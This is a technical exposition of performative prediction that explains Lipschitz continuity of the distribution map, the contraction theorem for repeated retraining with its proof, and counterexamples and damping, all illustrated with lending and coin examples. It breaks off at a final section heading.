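# Lipschitz continuity of the distribution map in performative prediction: why repeated retraining needs it, and when agents' responses break it

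## Repeated retraining when the deployed model changes its own data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with models whose deployment changes the data they predict. The usual example is a lender that fits a model to past loans and uses it to decide who gets credit. Applicants learn what raises their score and present themselves differently, say by closing a credit line or paying down a card the month before they apply. The new applications then differ from the data used to fit the model, so the lender retrains, and applicants adjust again. This cycle can settle down after a few rounds or go on forever, depending largely on how much the applications change when the model changes a little. Researchers usually assume Lipschitz continuity, which caps the ratio of the change in the applications to the change in the model.

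Credit models can also change the data through interest rates. A high predicted risk of default can lead to a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a lender might handle this by predicting default at each interest rate. They regard strategic changes by applicants as the harder problem, because those changes undo the correlations the model learned from past data.

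Economists encountered this problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the activity it described, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. When both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome as a continuous function of the forecast must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

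Continuity does not guarantee that a forecaster who keeps publishing the latest outcome will converge to a forecast that comes true, even when one exists. Suppose the outcome is always 1 minus the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 comes true, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 publishes 0.8 next, then 0.2 again, and never reaches 0.5.

### The distribution map and the retraining map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its present form. A model has a parameter vector θ in a closed, convex set Θ. For the lender, θ might hold the weights on income, number of credit lines and other features. A data point z = (x, y) consists of an applicant's features x and outcome y, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that point. Ordinary supervised learning draws z from a fixed distribution, but here the distribution depends on the deployed model.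 The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) that the lender observes after deploying θ.

The distribution map depends only on the currently deployed θ, so deploying the same θ in March and again in October produces the same D(θ), whatever the lender deployed in between. This is a substantial idealisation, because real applicants take time to react and remember earlier rules.

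The natural score for a model is its average loss on the data it causes, its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

This is awkward to minimise, since θ enters both through the loss and through the distribution, and the lender usually does not know D. Retraining avoids the difficulty by holding the distribution still while it fits the next model. The *retraining map* G describes one round:

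G(θ) = the φ in Θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; φ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

*Repeated risk minimisation*, or retraining for short, starts from some θ₀ and sets θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. The definition assumes the lender sees each D(θ) without sampling error.

A model is *performatively stable* if G(θ) = θ. Such a model minimises expected loss on the distribution it causes, so retraining returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the two properties differ in practice. A lender can check stability by deploying the model, collecting applications, refitting and comparing the two models. To check optimality, the lender would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself cause, which nobody has seen.

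### Stability without optimality: a biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin flip to show how the two notions differ. A feature X takes the values −1 and +1. The coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias, θ is the deployed parameter and ε is how strongly the model influences the outcome. The model predicts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error (Y − ½ − θX)².

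Suppose the model θ is in force. Under squared error the best forecast of Y is its true average given X, which is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. A refit therefore gives

G(θ) = μ + εθ,

and solving G(θ) = θ gives the stable point μ/(1 − ε).

The optimum takes one more step. Write a = μ + εθ. The expected squared error is the variance of the coin, ¼ − a², plus the squared error in the forecast probability, (a − θ)². The a² terms cancel:

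PR(θ) = ¼ − 2aθ + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This parabola has its lowest point at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable point is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222 and the optimum is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and converges to the stable point. In this example, the performative risk there is only slightly higher than at the optimum, about 0.2006 compared with 0.2000.

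When X = +1, the model at the stable point forecasts heads with probability 0.722, and heads come up 72.2% of the time. At the optimum the forecast is 0.75, but heads come up only 72.5% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is slightly too high, yet its loss is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by changing the data *steering*, in contrast to learning. Retraining involves only learning, so even if it reaches a stable point, that model need not be optimal.

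### How far the data move

In the coin example a single number, ε, measures how strongly the data react to the model. For distribution maps in general one first needs a distance between distributions. Perdomo and colleagues use the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, W1, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth with total mass 1. Moving an amount m over a distance r costs m times r, and W1(P, Q) is the least total cost of turning heap P into heap Q. In symbols,

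W1(P, Q) = min E‖X − Y‖,

where the minimum runs over all ways of drawing X and Y together such that X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. Each such joint distribution is a transport plan, a record of how much mass goes from where to where.

The same distance has a second formula, the dual form:

W1(P, Q) = sup |E f(X) − E f(Y)|,

where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and f runs over all *1-Lipschitz* functions, those with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every x and y. So W1 is also the largest difference that a change from P to Q can make to the mean of any function with slope at most 1.

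Together, the two formulas bound the distance. Any transport plan, optimal or not, gives an upper bound, as Panaretos and Zemel (2018) stress in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, and any test function f gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, they give the distance exactly.

If one distribution has all its mass at a and another has all its mass at b, the only transport plan moves everything from a to b, so W1 = ‖a − b‖. For example, if every applicant used to declare an income of 30 and now declares 32, the distance is 2. A measure that depended only on whether the distributions overlap would give the same value for a move to 32 as for a move to 300.

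Shifting any distribution P by a vector s produces a distribution at W1 distance ‖s‖ from P. Moving every point by s moves the mass an average distance of ‖s‖, so W1 is at most ‖s‖. For the lower bound, let f(x) be the position of x along the direction of s. This function is 1-Lipschitz and its mean changes by ‖s‖, so W1 is at least ‖s‖.

With W1 in place, a distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′ in Θ.

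This is Lipschitz continuity with constant ε, where Euclidean distance measures changes in the model and W1 measures changes in the data. The coin example satisfies it with the same ε that appears in its definition. Replacing θ with θ′ changes the probability of heads by ε|θ − θ′| at either value of X, and that much probability moves a distance of 1, the distance between heads and tails. Perdomo and colleagues also built a credit-scoring simulation in which deploying θ shifts every applicant's manipulable features by −ε times the matching weights in θ. By the shift rule, this response is ε-sensitive, but such a regular response depends on what it costs applicants to change their features. The main theorem Perdomo and colleagues prove is that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is small enough for the loss function being used.

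### A step, a cube root and a straight line

Lipschitz continuity is the strictest of three common conditions on D. A simple family of maps shows how they differ. Let θ be a number between 0 and 1, and let D(θ) put all its mass at the single point h(θ). The W1 distance between two point masses is the distance between their points, so W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) = |h(θ) − h(θ′)|, and D has the same continuity properties as h.

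A distribution map D is *continuous* if W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) goes to zero as θ′ approaches θ. The step function h(θ) = 0 for θ < ½ and h(θ) = 1 for θ ≥ ½ is not continuous. For example, the models 0.4999 and 0.5 are almost the same, but they produce data one unit apart.

A map D is *Hölder continuous* if there are a constant C and a power α between 0 and 1 such that W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ C‖θ − θ′‖^α. The cube root h(θ) = θ^(1/3) satisfies this with C = 1 and α = 1/3, but it is not Lipschitz near zero. Raising θ from 0 to 0.001 moves the data by 0.1, a hundred times as far as the model moved. Raising it from 0 to 0.000001 moves the data by 0.01, ten thousand times as far. Smaller steps from 0 move the data less, but the ratio grows without bound, so no constant ε works for all of them.

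The straight line h(θ) = θ/2 is Lipschitz with ε = ½, since the data always move half as far as the model. On a bounded set of parameters, every Lipschitz map is Hölder continuous and every Hölder continuous map is continuous, but neither converse holds.

In all three examples, each D(θ) has an *atom*, a single point with positive probability, so its cumulative distribution function jumps at that point. This doesn't affect whether the map from θ to D(θ) is continuous. Under the straight line, an atom moves smoothly as θ changes, and the map itself jumps only under the step.

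### Two conditions on the loss

The effect of a shift in the data on the next model also depends on the loss. Write ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The loss is *γ-strongly convex*, for some γ > 0, if for every data point z and all θ and θ′

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Strong convexity means that the loss rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. The expected loss then has exactly one minimiser, and moving away from it raises the expected loss by at least γ/2 times the squared distance. If γ is 0, the loss is still convex but may be flat or nearly flat around its minimum, so a tiny change in the data can move the minimiser a long way.

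The loss is *β-smooth* if its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters and at most β times as fast as the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Perdomo and colleagues assume both inequalities. Exact retraining needs only the second, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the convergence theorem without the first. A larger β allows a small change in the data to shift the fitted model further, while a larger γ limits that shift.

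Squared loss on a single number makes all of this easy to compute. Take ℓ(z; θ) = ½(z − θ)². Its gradient is θ − z, the form that *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses to verify smoothness for a simulation. A unit change in θ or in z changes the gradient by one unit, so β = 1, and the curvature is 1 as well, so γ = 1. (Without the factor ½ both constants become 2 and their ratio stays the same.) The expected loss of a candidate φ has derivative φ − E[Z], which is zero at φ = E[Z]. As long as that value lies in Θ, retraining just takes the mean of the latest data:

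G(θ) = E[Z], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Suppose the lender's model is a single number that forecasts the average declared income. If applicants declare an average income of 41 after the lender deploys the model, retraining sets the next model to 41.

Under this rule, retraining can settle even if the map jumps. For the step above, G(θ) = h(θ), so a lender who starts at 0.3 moves to 0 and stays there, while one who starts at 0.7 moves to 1 and stays there. The map can also jump without changing the mean. Let D(θ) be a point mass at 0 for θ < ½, and for θ ≥ ½ let it put half its mass at −1 and half at +1. All the mass moves one unit when θ crosses ½, so the map jumps by 1 in W1 and is not ε-sensitive for any ε. The mean is 0 on both sides, so retraining reaches 0 in one round from any starting point.

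## Why a Lipschitz distribution map makes retraining converge

If the distribution map jumps, retraining may have no stable model to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome Y is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is (Y − θ)². A forecaster who deploys 0.3 sees only 1s and retrains to 1. Deploying 1 makes every outcome 0, so the next model is 0. Deploying 0 makes every outcome 1 again, so the models alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

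Retraining doesn't converge from any other starting point either. G takes only the values 0 and 1, so a stable model would have to be one of these, but G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 0. An optimal model still exists at θ = ½, with a loss of ¼. Any larger θ misses the outcome 0 by more than ½, and any smaller θ misses the outcome 1 by more than ½.

The direction of the jump matters, since retraining settled at once under the earlier map, which stepped up at ½. A general guarantee therefore needs an assumption that excludes the downward step. In this one-dimensional problem, continuity would guarantee that a stable model exists, but not that retraining reaches it. Lipschitz continuity with a small enough constant guarantees both.

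### The contraction theorem

Suppose that the loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the data, and that D is ε-sensitive. Write ρ = εβ/γ. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues then states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′ in Θ.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model θ_PS, and retraining from any θ₀ satisfies

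‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρ^t ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

If two lenders face identical populations and deploy models a distance 1 apart, their models are at most ρ apart after one round of retraining and at most ρ² apart after two. A map that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1 is called a *contraction*.

Much of the later theory builds on this result. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier work on convergence to stability assumed the same Lipschitz condition.

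### The proof

Let θ and θ′ be two deployed models, and let g = G(θ) and g′ = G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. Let F(φ) be the expected loss of a model φ on D(θ), and H(φ) its expected loss on D(θ′). Then g minimises F and g′ minimises H. The proof bounds the distance between g and g′.

Strong convexity of F gives two inequalities:

F(g) ≥ F(g′) + ∇F(g′)·(g − g′) + (γ/2)‖g − g′‖²,

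F(g′) ≥ F(g) + (γ/2)‖g − g′‖².

The second has no gradient term because g is the minimiser. Moving from g towards any other point of Θ cannot lower F to first order, so the missing term is zero or positive. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

γ‖g − g′‖² ≤ ∇F(g′)·(g′ − g).

Since g′ minimises H, the same first-order argument shows that ∇H(g′)·(g′ − g) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the right-hand side can only make that side larger:

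γ‖g − g′‖² ≤ (∇F(g′) − ∇H(g′))·(g′ − g).

Both gradients are now at the same model, g′, and they differ only because the data differ. This is where W1 comes in. Define u(z) = ∇ℓ(z; g′)·(g′ − g). The right-hand side is the mean of u under D(θ) minus its mean under D(θ′). When the data point moves from z to z′, the gradient changes by at most β‖z − z′‖, so u changes by at most β‖g − g′‖ times ‖z − z′‖. The slope of u is therefore at most β‖g − g′‖, and by the dual form of W1 the difference in its means is at most

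β‖g − g′‖ · W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ εβ‖g − g′‖ · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Together, the two bounds give γ‖g − g′‖² ≤ εβ‖g − g′‖ · ‖θ − θ′‖. If g = g′, the first claim of the theorem is trivial. Otherwise, dividing both sides by γ‖g − g′‖ proves it.

The second claim follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is short enough to prove here. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so step t + 1 has length at most ρ^t‖θ₁ − θ₀‖. If ρ is below 1, the lengths of all steps after round t add up to at most

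ρ^t‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/(1 − ρ),

which goes to zero. The models therefore converge, and their limit lies in Θ because Θ is closed. G is continuous, so the limit is a fixed point of G, which makes it stable. There cannot be two stable models a and b, because then ‖a − b‖ = ‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≤ ρ‖a − b‖, which forces a = b. The convergence rate comes from applying the first claim to θ_t and θ_PS once per round.

After a single round, a lender who knows ρ can use the sum of the remaining steps to bound the distance to the stable model without knowing where that model is.

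Retraining can take many more rounds when ρ is close to 1. Cutting the distance to the stable model by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 10 rounds if ρ = 0.5, 66 if ρ = 0.9 and 688 if ρ = 0.99.

### Where each assumption enters

Strong convexity turns a difference between gradients into a bound on the distance between minimisers. If γ = 0, the left-hand side of the key inequality is zero, so the inequality does not bound ‖g − g′‖. The proof uses the dual form of W1 to apply both the bound on how the gradient responds to data and the ε-sensitivity of D. It uses ρ < 1 only at the end, so G is Lipschitz with constant ρ even when ρ ≥ 1.

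The stable model only has to be the best one in Θ for the data it induces, so the proof holds even if no model in Θ predicts well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that this differs from the economists' setting, where a perfect private forecast was possible.

Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that only the expected loss has to be strongly convex, for each distribution that can arise. In their example, the loss is ½(θ − y)² − xθ², where x is −1 or +1 with equal probability whatever the model. When x = +1, this loss curves downwards in θ. Averaging over x removes the second term and leaves ½(θ − y)², which has curvature 1.

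If the expected loss is not strongly convex, a lender can add a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the starting model. The penalty doesn't involve the data, so it raises γ by α and leaves ε and β unchanged, and a large enough α brings ρ below 1. Retraining then converges to a model that is stable for the penalised loss but may not be stable for the original one. Perdomo and colleagues show that a suitable α keeps this model's performative risk within a constant times √ε/(1 − ε) of the lowest possible, provided the loss is smooth, convex, and Lipschitz in both data and parameters, Θ is bounded, and ε is below 1.

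### A forecast that raises its own outcome

The simplest example of convergence has an outcome that is always 1 + εθ. Perdomo and colleagues use this family to test the limits of their theorem. With the loss ½(z − θ)², for which β = γ = 1, retraining copies the latest outcome:

G(θ) = 1 + εθ, so ρ = ε.

With ε = 0.5 and starting from 0, retraining produces the models 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which converge to 2. At 2 the outcome is 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, so the forecast is correct. The distance to this stable model starts at 2 and halves in every round. This is exactly the rate the theorem guarantees, so that rate cannot be improved without further assumptions.

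### Changing the units does not help

Whether the condition ε < γ/β holds does not depend on the units in which the lender writes the model. Doubling every parameter halves ε, since the same change in the data now corresponds to twice the change in the parameters. But Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues observe in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that the other constants change too, and that ρ stays the same.

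To see why, replace θ with φ = cθ for some c > 0. Then ε becomes ε/c. A gradient with respect to φ is 1/c times the gradient with respect to θ, so β becomes β/c. Curvature involves two derivatives, so γ becomes γ/c². The factors cancel:

(ε/c)(β/c)/(γ/c²) = εβ/γ.

This works only if β measures the gradient's response to the data alone. The gradient's response to the parameters involves two derivatives in θ, so it scales with 1/c², like γ. The original theorem uses a single β for both responses, so a change of units can make the condition look much worse. If we write the model in the earlier example as φ = θ/10, the outcome 1 + 0.5θ becomes 1 + 5φ, so ε = 5. The loss is ½(z − 10φ)², and its gradient is 100φ − 10z. The gradient changes 10 times as fast as the data and 100 times as fast as the parameter, and the curvature is 100. Using only the response to the data, β = 10 and ρ = 5 · 10/100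 = 0.5, as before. If β had to cover both responses, it would be 100 and ρ would be 5, so the theorem would seem not to apply even though retraining halves the error every round. Lee and Zrnic keep two separate constants and use only the one for the data in their convergence condition.

Rescaling the data also leaves ρ unchanged, because it multiplies ε and divides β by the same factor. But rescaling different parameters by different factors can change ρ, because it changes which models count as close together.

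### A large ρ does not prove failure

The constant ε has to hold for every pair of models in Θ, including models the lender would never deploy. If the distribution map is steep in just one region of Θ, ρ can exceed 1 even if retraining leaves that region quickly.

For example, suppose θ runs from 0 to 10 and the outcome is 1 + θ/2 up to θ = 4, where it equals 3. The outcome then rises with slope 3 to 4.2 at θ = 4.4 and stays at 4.2 for every larger θ. Under the loss ½(z − θ)², ρ is 3. But retraining from 10 gives 4.2, 3.6, 2.8, 2.4, 2.2 and so on, converging to 2. Retraining converges to 2 from any other start too, because the outcome lies strictly between the forecast and 2 whenever the forecast isn't already 2.

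W1 also counts changes in the data that don't affect the fitted model, such as a wider spread around the same mean when the lender forecasts only the mean.

If ρ is above 1, the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining converges. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise say that convergence isn't guaranteed without the assumptions, but they don't say that retraining fails. Still, no theorem that uses only ε, β and γ could guarantee convergence at ρ = 1, because if the outcome is always 1 minus the forecast, then ρ = 1 and the forecast never settles unless it starts at 0.5.

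### Gradient steps instead of full retraining

Lenders with large models may not want to compute an exact minimiser every time. In *repeated gradient descent*, they take one step downhill on the current data and deploy the result:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E[∇ℓ(Z; θ_t)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

η is the step size, and a step that would leave Θ ends at the nearest point of Θ instead. This method does need a bound on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, since otherwise a step could overshoot. In this subsection, β bounds how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and with the data.

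Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence for step sizes up to 2/(β + γ) under a stricter condition:

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

With β = γ = 1, this requires ε below 0.2 when the step size η is 1, and below about 0.5 when η is very small. Exact retraining converges for any ε below 1. The authors left open whether gradient descent actually needs a smaller ε or their analysis was too loose.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tightened the earlier analysis by proving that gradient descent converges geometrically for every ε < γ/β if the stable model lies in the interior of Θ and the step size is (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²). They also showed that when ε ≥ γ/β, gradient descent can fail to converge whatever positive step sizes are used, so γ/β is the exact limit for it as well as for repeated retraining.

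Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why, following an argument by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao. If the lender could compute gradients on the stable model's data, D(θ_PS), gradient descent would be solving an ordinary problem with fixed data. The gradient on the actual data differs from this ideal gradient by at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖, by the same use of W1 as in the proof above. Strong convexity makes the ideal gradient at least γ‖θ − θ_PS‖ long. If εβ < γ, the error is shorter than the ideal gradient, so the actual step points less than 90 degrees from the ideal one. The error also shrinks to zero as the model approaches θ_PS.

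Gradient descent can be much slower, however. For the outcome 1 + 0.5θ, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' step size is 0.2, which makes the update θ_{t+1} = 0.9θ_t + 0.2. Starting from 0, the first three updates give 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542, and it takes 51 rounds to come within 0.01 of the stable model, compared with 8 for exact retraining. A step size of 1 would reproduce exact retraining in this example and converge at ε = 0.5, well above the limit of ε = 0.2 in the original condition.

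### Retraining on a finite sample

Real lenders fit the next model to a sample from D(θ). Sampling error moves the fitted model even when the deployed model stays the same, so retraining can only get close to θ_PS. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with high probability, retraining comes within a chosen distance δ of θ_PS and stays there if ε < γ/(2β), the data have light enough tails, and each sample is large enough.

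The factor 2 comes from the triangle inequality. The sample differs from D(θ_PS) because it is finite and because it is drawn from D(θ_t). The proof requires samples large enough that sampling error adds at most εδ to the W1 distance, and the gap between θ_t and θ_PS adds at most ε‖θ_t − θ_PS‖. As long as θ_t is more than δ away from θ_PS, the total is below 2ε‖θ_t − θ_PS‖, and each round multiplies the distance to θ_PS by at most 2ρ. Once θ_t is within δ, the next model is within 2ρδ, which is less than δ.

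The main difficulty is the sample size, which has to grow like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. The growth is this fast because samples approximate high-dimensional distributions slowly in W1. For applicants with ten features and one outcome, m is 11. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 100^11 = 10^22 applicants per round, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Halving δ multiplies this by 2,048.

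No lender could collect that much data, but the requirement comes from the method of proof, which requires the sample to match the whole distribution. Retraining only needs accurate average gradients. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential data requirement by analysing stochastic gradient descent, in which the lender deploys a model, sees one applicant, takes a small gradient step and deploys again. If ε < γ/β and the gradients have bounded average squared size, the expected squared distance to θ_PS falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. This is the usual rate for fixed data, with γ − εβ in place of γ.

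Deploying a new model after every applicant is rarely practical, so in a second version the lender takes more and more gradient steps between deployments. This requires far fewer deployments but somewhat more data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested both versions by estimating the mean of a normal distribution that shifts with the estimate. Waiting between deployments worked better when the shift was strong and worse when it was weak.

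Even with good methods, feedback makes data less informative about the stable model. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, compare two worlds in which the outcome is 1 with probability a + Lθ and a + δ + Lθ, and 0 otherwise. At any given θ the two probabilities differ by δ, but the stable models, a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), differ by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the estimated probability becomes an error of 0.1 in the stable model. Since halving a sampling error takes four times the data, the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times as much data as without feedback at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

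Mahrous and Di Pietro study prediction sets, which should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability at the stable model. They prove that no method that gives informative sets can avoid this extra penalty in the worst case. They measure sensitivity in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give any event. For outcomes that are 0 or 1, total variation equals W1.

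### How far a stable model can be from an optimal one

Convergence to a stable model is more useful if that model also has low performative risk. Let L_z be a bound on how fast the loss itself changes with the data, so that |ℓ(z; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ)| ≤ L_z‖z − z′‖ for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The proof compares the loss of θ_PO on two distributions, D(θ_PS) and D(θ_PO). Let r be the distance between θ_PO and θ_PS. On D(θ_PS), θ_PS minimises the loss, so by strong convexity the loss of θ_PO is at least (γ/2)r² higher than PR(θ_PS). Since θ_PO is optimal, PR(θ_PS) is at least PR(θ_PO), so the loss of θ_PO must fall by at least (γ/2)r² when the data change from D(θ_PS) to D(θ_PO). But these distributions are at most εr apart in W1, so the loss can fall by at most L_zεr. Hence (γ/2)r² ≤ L_zεr,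 which gives the bound r ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

This argument uses neither β nor the condition ρ < 1, so it also applies when retraining diverges or several stable models exist. It does require a finite L_z, which squared loss lacks when the data are unbounded, because its slope grows with the error.

In the biased-coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model is about 0.222 and the optimal one is 0.25. If θ lies between 0 and ½, then L_z = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound on the distance between the two models is 0.1. The actual distance is about 0.028.

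When ε is larger, the bound may not exclude any model in Θ. Perdomo and colleagues note that the performative risk can be concave, curving downwards everywhere, even when ρ is below 1. In the coin example, suppose μ = 0, ε = 0.75, and θ ranges from −½ to ½. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so from 0.4 it goes to 0.3, then 0.225, and converges geometrically to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is ¼ − ½θ², so θ = 0 is the worst model in Θ. It always forecasts 50% for a coin that its own forecast makes fair, and its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.125 at θ = ½ or −½.

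## What happens when the map is Lipschitz but convergence is not guaranteed

The contraction theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, a gradient that responds smoothly to the data, and a ρ below 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that each assumption is necessary by constructing a problem that violates it and in which retraining never converges. In all three problems the outcome is an affine function of the deployed model, so the distribution map is Lipschitz.

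### Three counterexamples

In the first problem, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is convex but linear in θ, so γ = 0. If the lender has deployed θ, a candidate φ has loss εβθφ, which is lowest at φ = −1 when θ is positive and at φ = 1 when θ is negative. A lender who deploys 0.01 therefore retrains to −1, then to 1, and keeps alternating between them. The model 0 is stable, because every candidate has the same loss on its data, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. This happens however small ε is, as long as it is positive. If the lender adds a penalty (α/2)φ² to the loss, retraining gives −(εβ/α)θ instead, and repeated retraining shrinks the model towards 0 whenever α is above εβ.

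The second problem has a strongly convex loss with a kink:

ℓ(y; θ) = C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

The outcome is again εθ. Let ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, with θ between −5 and 5. If the lender deploys 2, the outcome is 0.2. The first term of the loss then falls steeply as the candidate decreases, until it goes flat at −5, where 0.2 · (−5) = −1, so the refit is −5. Deploying −5 makes the outcome −0.5, and the first term now goes flat at 2, because −0.5 · 2 = −1. The next refit is therefore 2, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues show that for every positive γ and ε, some large enough C produces such a cycle, provided Θ contains both points.

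Retraining fails to converge here because the gradient is not Lipschitz in the data. At θ = −5, the gradient jumps by 8 as the outcome passes 0.2, so no finite β bounds its rate of change. A stable model exists at θ = 0.2, but near it retraining maps θ to 1 − 4θ, so each round quadruples the distance from the stable model.

The third problem again uses squared loss and the outcome 1 + εθ, so ρ = ε and retraining sets θ to the latest outcome. If ε = 1, every round adds 1 to θ, and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, the stable model is −1, but each round doubles the distance to it, so a lender who starts at 0 deploys 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. The loss (γ/2)θ² − βyθ extends the example to other values of β and γ. Retraining with this loss sets θ to β/γ times the outcome, so each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by exactly ρ.

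### The direction of the response

In practice parameters are usually bounded, and then it matters a lot whether the data move with the model or against it. Suppose θ lies between −R and R, with R above 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². Each refit sets θ to the latest outcome, or to the nearest endpoint if that outcome falls outside the interval. The outcomes 1 + 2θ and 1 − 2θ both have ρ = 2, but the first moves with the model and the second moves against it.

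When the outcome is 1 + 2θ, a higher forecast raises the outcome, which raises the next forecast. With R = 5, a lender who starts at 0 deploys 1, 3 and then 5, and stays at 5. One who starts at −1.2 moves down to −5 and stays there. Retraining converges from every start even though ρ is 2, and the stable models are −5, −1 and 5. Only −1 forecasts the outcome correctly. At 5 the outcome is 11, and 5 is stable only because Θ contains nothing closer to 11.

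Under 1 − 2θ the forecast is self-defeating. The only stable model is 1/3, and each round doubles the distance from it and switches sides. Starting from 0, the lender deploys 1, −1, 3, −5, 5, −5, 5 and so on. Every start except 1/3 ends in this cycle between −R and R. Because ε only bounds the size of the response, it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Moving part of the way

The cycle arises because retraining overshoots, so the lender can try moving only part of the way to the new minimiser. *Damped* retraining sets

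θ_{t+1} = (1 − λ)θ_t + λG(θ_t)

for some λ between 0 and 1. Under 1 − 2θ, away from the ends, this multiplies the distance to 1/3 by |1 − 3λ|, so any λ below 2/3 works. With λ = ½ and a start at 0, the models are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, closing in on 1/3. Under 1 + 2θ the factor is 1 + λ, so damping only slows the drift away from −1.

With a single parameter on a bounded interval, damping converges to a stable model if λ is at most 1/(1 + ρ), however large ρ is. Raising the deployed parameter then never lowers the next one, because (1 − λ)θ rises at least as fast as λG(θ) can fall. So if the first step goes up, no later step goes down, and the parameter rises to a limit in the interval. Likewise, if the first step goes down, the parameter falls to a limit. On the whole real line there may be no limit, and under 1 + 2θ no positive λ helps. For this loss, damped retraining is gradient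 descent with step size λ, so gradient descent fails here too.

With several parameters, damping works if the data don't follow the model too closely in any direction. Suppose that for some c below 1

(θ − θ′)·(G(θ) − G(θ′)) ≤ c‖θ − θ′‖² for all θ and θ′.

If two lenders use damped retraining on identical populations, each round multiplies the squared distance between their models by at most

(1 − λ)² + 2λ(1 − λ)c + λ²ρ²,

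which is below 1 for every λ up to 1 that is also below 2(1 − c)/(1 − 2c + ρ²). For 1 − 2θ on the whole line, c = −2 and ρ = 2, which gives the limit 2/3 again. If G turns a two-parameter model by 90 degrees and doubles its length, then c = 0 and the limit is 2/5.

Damping leaves the stable models where they were, since (1 − λ)θ + λG(θ) equals θ exactly when G(θ) does. A penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 generally moves them. In the example 1 + 2θ on [−5, 5], adding the penalty θ² changes the refit to (1 + 2θ)/3, and retraining then converges to 1 from any starting point. But 1 was not stable in the original problem, since deploying it there produces an outcome of 3. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) object to extra regularisation because it may eliminate the equilibria that the lender cared about.

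### Existence without convergence

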